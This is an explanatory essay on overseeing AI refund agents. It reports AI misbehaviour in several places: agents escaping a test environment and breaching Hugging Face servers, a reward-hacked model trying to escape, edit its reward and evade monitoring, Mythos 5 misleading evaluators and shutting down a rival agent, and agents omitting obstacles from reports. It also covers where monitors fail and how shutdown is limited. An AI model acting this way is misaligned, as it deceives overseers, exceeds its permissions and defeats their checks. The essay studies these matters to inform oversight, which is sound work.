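The retailer could use a second program to choose which refunds an employee checks. An automated supervisor is software that checks another system's actions and can block them or escalate them to a person. A spending cap also blocks actions, but only by comparing a number with a limit. A supervisor built on an AI model can interpret a customer's message or a command that nobody anticipated, but it can also misinterpret them.

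### From a proposed action to a decision

In March 2026, Anthropic described the design of auto mode, the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, since reading changes nothing and users can usually reverse the edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder before they go ahead.

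The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the text that the agent's tools return, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included this material in a test, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But removing it also hides useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

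The classifier checks each action against more than twenty blocking rules, including those against irreversible deletion, switching off logs and sending data outside the company. A company can change these rules and list the systems it trusts. The classifier also checks whether the user authorized the action. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches from a remote server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

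A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage considers the same material more carefully and may allow it. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If there is no one to ask, the software ends the run.

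People still write the rules, take over after repeated blocks, and handle what the classifier may not approve. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. To do these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

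At the refund desk, a similar supervisor could compare each proposed refund with the policy, the photograph and the delivery record. It could allow clear claims for broken goods and block a second refund on the same order. It could escalate claims for missing parcels, because a second program could not settle them any better than the first.

### Error rates when danger is rare

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions that agents had taken for its employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. In a second test, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the classifier missed 17 per cent, or about 9. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The second test included only overreach that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, so it left out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be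 harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent.

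Even 40 false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Let $d$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $c$ the share of dangerous actions that the supervisor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{dc}{dc+(1-d)f}$$

If 5 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, auto mode catches about 4 of them and also blocks about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in 11 is correct. With the first stage alone, about one block in 180 would be correct. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, two thirds of the blocks would be correct with the same classifier. A company therefore can't judge a supervisor by how often its blocks are correct without knowing how common dangerous actions are.

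The number of blocks is also a poor measure. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at its customer Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block, so false alarms could account for most of Gusto's figure.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a false block usually means the agent has to try once more. If every block went to an employee instead, ten out of eleven would interrupt her unnecessarily.

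The balance is better at the refund desk if one decision in a thousand is bad. At auto mode's error rates, a software supervisor would flag 24 of the day's 29 bad decisions, along with about 115 good ones. An employee could check all 139 in under two hours, compared with 360 hours for all 28,800 decisions. The retailer would still miss about five bad decisions a day. Auto mode's error rates come from programming, so a supervisor for refunds could do better or worse.

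Giving the classifier more information can reduce the misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so the 7 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 17 per cent.

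### The comparison of flagged sessions

Tests with known answers don't show how much harm a supervisor prevents in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to measure this by comparing flagged sessions. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

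Serious unrequested harm, defined as a score of 7 or more, occurred in 6.3 per cent of cases under manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The way sessions were selected could have produced this gap even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 in auto mode, and 24 of each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for auto mode. Anthropic does not say how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

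Users' choice of mode could also make auto mode look safer than it is, because those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have used manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm. However, agents can work longer without interruption in auto mode, so each session may have included more opportunities for harm, which could hide some of auto mode's advantage.

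The scoring could also have favoured auto mode. If the model that scored the sessions missed the same kinds of harm that the classifier missed, auto mode would have looked safer than it was. The comparison agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, but it can't show how much of the gap auto mode caused.

### Two supervisors with the same blind spots

If one supervisor misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, a retailer might add a second that is equally good. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 17 per cent of 17 per cent, or about 3 per cent. But if $m$ is each supervisor's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

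$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the two supervisors together miss about 10 per cent. With a correlation of 1, they miss 17 per cent, the same as either one alone.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that AI models from one family can make the same mistakes because they share their design, training data and training rewards. If one model writes a program and another reviews it without a separate statement of what the program should do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

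*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to choose the same wrong answers, especially when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Upgrading both supervisors may therefore help each one miss fewer errors, but make the errors it still misses more likely to be ones the other misses too.

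Buying the second supervisor from another developer may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The 2025 study had found a difference between developers, but its main analysis used multiple-choice questions, while the 2026 study used datasets of preferences between answers. Neither study measured how often two supervisors allow the same dangerous action.

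People can also miss the dangers that a program misses. Anthropic's testers refused 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones it allowed.

Giving the supervisors different evidence may help more. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models that all judge a payment by reading the same invoice email. If each read a different source, a forged document would mislead only the model that read it. Published designs rarely work this way, according to the paper. At the refund desk, one supervisor could examine the customer's photograph, another the courier's record and a third the payment history. This might protect the retailer better than three stronger models reading the same message.

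The retailer also has to decide how to combine the two supervisors' decisions. If either can block an action, false alarms could double from 40 to about 80 in 10,000. If both must agree to block it, false alarms become rare, but two independent supervisors would let through 31 per cent of dangerous actions, compared with 3 per cent when either can block. The first arrangement suits emails containing a customer's address, because nobody can take them back once they are sent. The second might be acceptable for small refunds.

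### What OpenAI monitors

The largest developers use several layers of supervision to monitor their own models. In March 2026, OpenAI had a monitor that reviewed its internal programming agents' work after each session and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). By October it had a much larger system, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as deception or acting without authorization.

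OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news article. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its programming agent, and most work by somewhat less capable models.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's layers of monitoring. Probes of a model's internal activity provide a first screening that takes little compute, although OpenAI skips this step for frontier training runs and internal use of Codex. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the agent's records with network logs and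 other evidence from outside the conversation, which makes it somewhat more independent than a second reading of the same text.

The most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some automatically pause the work. But staff are not available as continuously as the agents. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running every alert around the clock. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts about internal Codex use are switched off, and the rest reach staff only during working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

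OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests. When it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it ran the replay, so a real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

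This supervision adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate that Xataka reported in August in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the version of the monitoring system that OpenAI used in July.

### Who checks the supervisor

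If every supervisor needs another to check all its decisions, the chain never ends. A company can end it by checking only a sample at each level and having people review the last, smallest set of cases.

The sample has to include actions that the supervisor allowed, because a review of its alarms can reveal only false alarms. OpenAI therefore sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that its probes do not flag to the next layer, NDTV Profit reports. At the refund desk, a 5 per cent sample would contain about 1,430 decisions a day, which employees would need 18 hours to check. If the supervisor missed five errors a day, the sample would include one about every four days. The retailer would need months to measure the miss rate with any precision, even if its employees noticed every error.

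The retailer can measure the supervisor's miss rate faster with invented cases. If it inserted 100 bad refunds and the supervisor missed 17, the retailer would know the miss rate on such refunds to within about 7 percentage points in a day. But the retailer can invent only errors it has thought of, so it still needs the random sample to find others.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, though Diario TI notes that the company has not published their detection rates. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, it also uses AI agents to search for new kinds of misbehaviour and to test whether its safeguards would catch them. OpenAI acknowledges in the article that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that blocking an action makes it harder to learn what the model would have done next.

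The supervisor also needs authority that the agents cannot take away. Unlike a foreman's authority, which depends on workers accepting it, an automated supervisor's authority depends on who can change its settings. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it misread an instruction not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, as applying to the alerts too. It could act on this mistake only because it had access to the alerts. Auto mode's rules forbid an agent to change its own permissions.

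People also need authority over the supervising software. In Claude Code, a company's administrators can turn auto mode off or add prohibitions that employees' requests cannot override. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The group and the committee consider the whole system of protections, so someone else has to respond to individual alerts.

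At the refund desk, the manager responsible for fast refunds would be a poor choice to control the supervising software's settings. Every false alarm delays a customer and hurts her results, while an unnoticed fraudulent refund looks like good service. The retailer could let her propose changes but require someone in its audit department to approve them after testing the new settings on old requests whose correct answers are known.

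## Judging results, and choosing and training systems that need less watching

Checking the steps of 40 refund agents takes many human reviewers, while software reviewers let some bad decisions through. The retailer could depend less on these checks by judging the agents' results (output control) or by choosing and training agents that make fewer mistakes (input control). Managers have long used these methods for work whose steps they could not judge, as in Ouchi's boutique and research laboratory.

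### When results arrive in time

Output control requires a manager to be able to tell whether a result is good, trace it to the decision that caused it, and learn of it before the same fault does much more harm. A program that assigns parcels to vans meets these conditions, because a parcel in the wrong van turns up within a day and the records show how it got there. Refunds are harder to control this way. When an agent refuses an honest claim, the customer may dispute the charge with her bank, but this can take weeks, and a customer who was paid for a dishonest claim will never complain.

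Delay matters more with agents than with clerks because agents handle far more requests before an error is found. If an error takes 30 days to discover, a full-time clerk settles about 2,000 requests in that time, while the 40 agents settle 864,000. The careless prompt that led agents to pay 24 invalid claims an hour would have cost 691,200 dollars over 30 days. It cost 4,320 dollars because a reviewer found the error sooner by checking a sample.

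High volume helps when results come back quickly. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a new version of its agents gets 2 decisions in a thousand wrong instead of 1. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it needs the right answers for about 24,000 decisions by each version. The agents can make 24,000 decisions in 20 hours, while a clerk would need about a year.

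However, somebody has to establish the right answers. At five minutes each, checking 48,000 requests would take 4,000 hours. Output control therefore takes little work mainly where the answer becomes known without an investigation, such as when a program fails its tests or a bank returns a payment.

### A score that covers part of the job

The retailer can immediately measure how many cases each agent closes, but it wants cases settled correctly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an article about paying people whose jobs have several parts when the employer can measure some parts better than others.

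In a simplified version of their model, a clerk puts effort $t_1$ into closing cases and $t_2$ into getting them right. This costs her $C(t_1,t_2)$ in fatigue and lost leisure. The retailer pays a bonus of $b_1$ for each unit of speed and $b_2$ for each unit of accuracy. She increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs her as much as it earns:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1}=b_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2}=b_2$$

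If working fast makes being careful more tiring, a higher bonus for speed makes the clerk less accurate unless the bonus for accuracy rises too. But the retailer can't pay a bonus for accuracy it can't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus for speed may then be zero, even if the employer can measure speed perfectly. On a fixed wage, the clerk has no reason to neglect the part of her job that nobody measures. This conclusion depends on her being willing to take some care without a bonus, as many people are.

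AI agents earn no bonus, so a score affects their work only if the retailer puts it in their instructions, uses it to choose between versions, or lets the supplier train new versions on it. Even choosing between versions by score can do a lot of damage. Suppose the score is the number of cases an agent closes per hour. An agent of version A closes 30, 29 of them correctly, and an agent of version B closes 40, 34 of them correctly, so B scores a third higher. If a correct settlement saves 2 dollars of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs 40 dollars, each version A agent earns the retailer 18 dollars an hour, while each version B agent loses it 172 dollars.

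Training on the score could be worse, because training reinforces whatever raises the count. Agents might learn to close a request whenever the customer is slow to reply, so that she has to write again and the request counts twice. If the retailer subtracted points for complaints, the agents might learn to pay everyone, since customers who get their money rarely complain. If it also subtracted points for money paid out, they might learn to refuse the customers least likely to object.

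Safety tests have the same weakness. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis who needs support. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

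At the refund desk, judging results means counting wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. The retailer could investigate 100 random requests a day and score the agents only on those. At half an hour each, this would take 50 hours of work a day. As long as the agents cannot tell which requests the auditors will choose, they can raise their score only by handling all requests better or by making their files more convincing. To guard against the latter, auditors could contact the customer and the courier instead of relying on the file.

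### How AI systems game their grading

AI developers face the multitask problem whenever they train a model by rewarding measured success. The model may learn to take shortcuts, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic found signs of it in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview and rewound three days of training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news article. In April it stopped changing its training environments (sets of tasks and the programs that grade them) for about a month to review them. More than 10 per cent of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

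To learn what such flaws do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of its real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its isolated test environment, attack internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, change its own reward function, and evade safety monitoring. Anthropic did not see comparable behaviour in the model before this training, or in its released models.

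This is a more serious distortion than the one Holmström and Milgrom described. A clerk with a bad bonus scheme neglects part of her job, but she may go back to careful work when the scheme ends. In Anthropic's experiment, bad grading changed the model itself, which affected its behavior in other situations. The experiment exaggerates the normal risk, because every environment was hackable, while about nine in ten environments in ordinary training had no known problem. Anthropic also does not consider reward hacking the only cause of misalignment.

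Anthropic's strongest models have gamed evaluations too. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators and users about the quality or completeness of its work. In one experiment, where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Agents in the tests also hid their own misconduct from evaluation or worsened another agent's rating. Anthropic designed these situations to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they don't show how often a model would do such things in ordinary work.

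Leaving known obstacles out of a report is a less dramatic problem, but it may matter more to a retailer. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a refund agent reports a case as settled without mentioning that it could not open the customer's photograph, the retailer's count of results will be wrong.

Punishing the cheating that developers notice may not be enough. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. This matches the Google training run in which a penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often. Developers also use scored tests to measure alignment, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,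 writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game these tests.

### Testing as recruitment

The retailer's equivalent of careful recruitment is testing models before giving one any authority. In some ways it can test a model much more thoroughly than a job applicant. It can have every candidate model settle the same 10,000 old requests, then change the customers' names and repeat the test.

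But even a perfect result leaves room for errors. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, its true error rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without an error, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 28,800 decisions a day, that still allows almost 9 errors a day. This may be acceptable for errors in 40-dollar refunds, but not for sending customers' addresses to strangers. To show with the same confidence that such a mistake would happen less than once a year, the retailer would need about 31.5 million tests without an error.

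The calculation also depends on the tests resembling the system's actual work. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can change with details such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question, and that a model that handles a user's first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A model that would refuse a direct request for an improper refund might grant it if the customer asks for sympathy first.

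Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect a model to behave better when it detects a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. On this evidence, tests are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often the chosen one will misbehave.

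Recruiters rely on track records as well as tests. A nurse with 20 years of good references has worked under many managers, often unobserved, and she could lose her licence if she abused their trust. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model has no comparable career, and its predecessor's record is only partial evidence about how it will behave. A scandal may hurt the developer's reputation, but the model has no future earnings to lose. The retailer therefore cannot infer a model's values from its past conduct, as it might infer a nurse's from how she acted when dishonesty would have benefited her.

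In return, the retailer can copy a model. To hire 40 trustworthy clerks, it has to judge 40 people and will misjudge some of them, whereas it can test one model and run 40 copies of it. This makes thorough testing much cheaper per worker, but it also concentrates the risk. Suppose any clerk, human or model, has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding the rule on gifts. Among 40 people who learned the rule separately, about two will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. With 40 copies of one model, the average number of faulty workers is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 40 get it wrong at once.

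### Training on principles and the clan

Ouchi distinguished three degrees of commitment to an organization. People who merely comply follow orders, people who identify with a respected trainer or group imitate them, and people who have internalized the organization's values believe in them. Compliance is enough for a bureaucracy, but a clan needs deep commitment because it evaluates its members so slowly and subtly that it can otherwise drift far off course before anyone corrects it.

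Ouchi's example of a successful clan was the hui, a Chinese-American lending society whose members made loans a bank would have considered far too risky. They did not state the interest rate. Membership depended on birth, so each borrower belonged to a network of relatives and acquaintances who knew a lot about him and upheld the same values.

Training on written principles is the closest AI equivalent to a clan's socialization. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. The developer trains it on the rewritten answers, and then on an AI model's judgments of which of two answers fits the principles better. A principle such as "treat customers fairly" can guide an agent when no rule covers a request.

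In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) draw on psychological research to argue that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalized them than when they merely fear punishment. They propose that an agent consult its rules before every consequential action, then proceed, change its plan or ask a person. The rules come in four layers, from those for the whole organization to those for a particular situation. In their case studies, having agents consult rules this way produced more consistent compliance than external enforcement did.

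But reading the rules before acting is closer to using a checklist than to joining a profession. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a model works through such rules afresh each time, does not remember them between sessions, and can reach different decisions on the same question. Principles that a developer has trained into a model persist because training changes its numerical weights. But training, too, only makes good behaviour more likely, and a cleverly worded message can still lead a model to break its principles.

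Members of a clan also watch one another. In a hui, a borrower who cheated would face people he had known all his life. Forty copies of one refund agent have the same training, but they do not form a community that notices misconduct and excludes the offender. Shared values are therefore easier to reproduce in software than the social ties that help people uphold them.

Gradually widening an agent's authority carries over better from human management. Ouchi's warehouse manager promoted workers to foreman after seeing their commitment. The retailer could first let the agents suggest refunds for clerks to approve or reject, then let them pay claims under 20 dollars, and later claims under 100. This gives the retailer evidence from real customers while mistakes still cost little.

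The retailer should measure the trial by more than the number of decisions. The agents can settle 3,000 requests in two and a half hours, which is too short to include a holiday rush or a new kind of fraud. Good behaviour with small claims is also weak evidence about large ones if dishonest customers wait until the limit rises. Each time the supplier changes the model, the retailer has to repeat at least part of the trial.

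### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A model's developer knows far more than a retailer about how the model was trained, so the developer's own case for trusting it is a good test of how much confidence training can justify. Anthropic published such a case in August 2026, covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

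Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection, and very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four arguments for the second claim. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training, and its examination of how it trained the current models, make it only "somewhat unlikely", so even Anthropic gives the training history limited weight on its own.

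Four moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, both the current assessment and the good record of earlier models would be weaker evidence. A training history can also contain mistakes. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed in its own report, including grading pressure on models' written reasoning and direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

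METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

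The review was fairly brief, and its only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. For a March review of an earlier model, METR (2026) had received other materials as well as an unredacted report. Anthropic could veto or redact parts of the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

The reason people agree that a model is safe matters, because it may not apply to the next model. An employer might safely leave a new clerk alone with a till that holds 50 dollars, without knowing whether he is honest. If the till later holds 50,000 dollars, she needs a better reason to trust him. Similarly, if a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm undetected, each gain in capability weakens the case for trusting it, even if its training has not changed.

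The review concerns catastrophes, and a retailer can tolerate far more uncertainty about $40 refunds. It can also limit how much the agents' refund tool can pay. This protection depends on the agents staying within their permissions, which OpenAI's agents did not do when they escaped from a test environment in July. Good training is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the retailer should set the agents' permissions according to what they could do if the training had failed.

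### Workerville

Even a well-trained model can behave differently in a bad workplace. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Workerville* by adapting research from organizational psychology on counterproductive work behaviour, meaning employees' conduct that harms their employer. They built 210 office tasks in a simulated environment containing things such as passwords, money, databases and approval records. Each task gave an agent legitimate work to finish and at least one way to do it unsafely.

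The researchers kept each task the same and changed the agent's surroundings. A simulated supervisor could encourage caution, say nothing about it, or press the agent to act before getting approval. Other AI agents, acting as colleagues, could warn against shortcuts or recommend them. The agent's long-term memory could contain lessons favouring caution, or resentment and examples of acting first and asking later. The researchers tested 16 of the 27 possible combinations, which gave 3,360 test cases for each of six models.

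Only the agent under test could use tools, so any harm came from its own actions. An AI judge then checked the record of each case for unauthorized disclosure, destructive operations and poor or incomplete work. The judge could consult similar examples that people had labelled, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones.

Agents behaved unsafely in 26.7 per cent of cases when their surroundings were neutral. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a harmful one raised the rate by 42.7 percentage points. Making the same change to colleagues raised it by 39.8 points, and making it to memory raised it by 33.5. All six models behaved unsafely more often after each change. The supervisor had the largest effect on disclosure, and colleagues had the largest effect on destructive operations.

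The effects of the three influences were not additive. Agents disclosed information without authorization in 16.5 per cent of the relevant cases when none of the influences was harmful, 60.1 per cent when two were, and 50.3 per cent when all three were. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third harmful influence may be redundant or may conflict with the others, but they did not test this.

Good influences did not reliably reduce unsafe behaviour either. Adding protective colleagues under a harmful supervisor reduced it by only 5.8 points overall, and it fell in just three of the six models. When the agent had a harmful memory, adding both a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues increased unsafe behaviour by 14.5 points, with a rise in all six models. Theories about injustice or resentment among employees cannot easily explain this. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can behave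 like people even when the causes differ.

The resemblance is partly a product of the design. The harmful supervisor treated the agent badly, but also asked it to skip checks, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. Some of the 42.7 points therefore probably reflect obedience to bad orders rather than a reaction to bad treatment. Such obedience is still a problem for bureaucratic control, which depends on workers following their superiors' instructions. Every task contained a risk, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real offices. All six models are also now behind the best available.

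Choosing a good model still helped. Tencent's HY-3 behaved unsafely in 21.4 per cent of cases under the harmful supervisor, compared with 30.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in neutral surroundings. But GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 13.9 per cent with a cautious memory to 79.0 per cent in one condition with two harmful influences. A retailer that tested it only in neutral surroundings would know little about how it would behave under other conditions.

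The refund agents' working conditions will change even if the model does not. In December, a manager may tell them to clear the queue by midnight, and their memories may fill with cases in which paying first and checking later caused no trouble. Before the holiday rush, the retailer could copy the agents' current memories into a test system, add messages from an impatient manager, and rerun its old refund requests.

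## Correcting an algorithm and holding someone accountable for it

If the rerun of old requests shows that an impatient manager's messages make the agents overpay, the retailer has to correct the agents before the rush begins. If clerks were paying invalid claims, the retailer would start by ordering them to stop. A clerk will usually obey because she accepts her manager's authority as part of the job, and because she could lose her pay, her reputation and perhaps the job itself.

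AI agents have no pay or career to lose. The retailer can give them new instructions, withdraw some of their permissions, have the model retrained, or shut the agents down. New instructions take minutes to write, but the model may not follow them. A lower limit on the refund tool works whatever the model does, though staff then have to handle the larger claims. Retraining can change behavior that instructions do not, but a retailer that rents its model depends on the supplier to do it.

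Shutdown is the closest equivalent to dismissal, but it is harder to use. A retailer with 420 clerks can dismiss one with little disruption. A serious fault in one agent, however, is probably shared by the other 39 copies, and if the retailer shuts them all down, it no longer has the staff to handle the 1,200 requests that arrive each hour. It may therefore tolerate a fault in its agents that it would dismiss a clerk for. Keeping the previous version ready to take over makes shutdown more practical, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

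### One repair for forty agents

Software is much easier to correct than a large staff in one respect, because a single repair reaches every copy. The program that counted the return period from the order instead of the delivery wrongly refused 576 requests a day. The retailer can change the rule for all 40 agents at once, while some of its 420 clerks would miss the announcement or forget it. If the error lasted ten days, the retailer can also use a program to find all 5,760 wrongly refused requests in the logs and pay the customers, which clerks' brief notes would rarely make possible.

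A mistaken repair also reaches every copy. If the new rule counts from the delivery date, the program might refuse claims for parcels that never arrived, because they have no delivery date. If such parcels account for 1 per cent of requests, the repair would cause 288 new wrongful refusals a day, all to customers whom the old rule treated correctly.

A programmer could foresee this problem by reading the new rule. Retraining is less predictable, because it changes numerical weights that the model uses for many kinds of request. Training the agents to be stricter about gifts might also make them stricter about broken kettles, and nobody could list all such effects beforehand.

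Developers sometimes block a bad result without fixing its cause. Google's image-recognition software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and the company reportedly responded by removing the gorilla category. This reliably prevented the offensive label but did not correct the underlying error. Grote and colleagues point out that it remained unclear whether the developers could not find a more complete solution or had not spent enough on looking for one.

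The retailer can limit the damage from a bad repair by trying it on two agents first. Together they settle 1,440 requests a day, so the missing-date error would cause about 14 wrongful refusals a day instead of 288. The other 38 agents would still make the old mistake about 547 times a day. The retailer could avoid most of the harm from both errors by holding every refusal that depends on a date until the trial is over, though some customers would wait longer for an answer.

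### A theory of control and accountability

Repairing the agents doesn't settle who should have prevented the error or who owes the customers an explanation. The retailer wrote the return policy, a programmer coded it, and a supplier built the model. In a theory published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026, Grote and colleagues argue that the risks of AI fall when the people who have to answer for a system can also control it.

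They divide control over a system into transparency, predictability and influence. The refund manager has some transparency, because she can read the logs, though she can't always tell why the agents acted as they did. She can predict their behavior only to a limited extent, since she can estimate how many errors they will make tomorrow but not which ones. She has considerable influence over them through their instructions and permissions.

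Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, which can question him, judge him and impose consequences. The forum may be an employer, a regulator, a court or the public. An AI agent can produce an explanation, but it has nothing to lose if the forum rejects the explanation. Grote and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually take on duties and give accounts of their actions, while legal liability stays with people.

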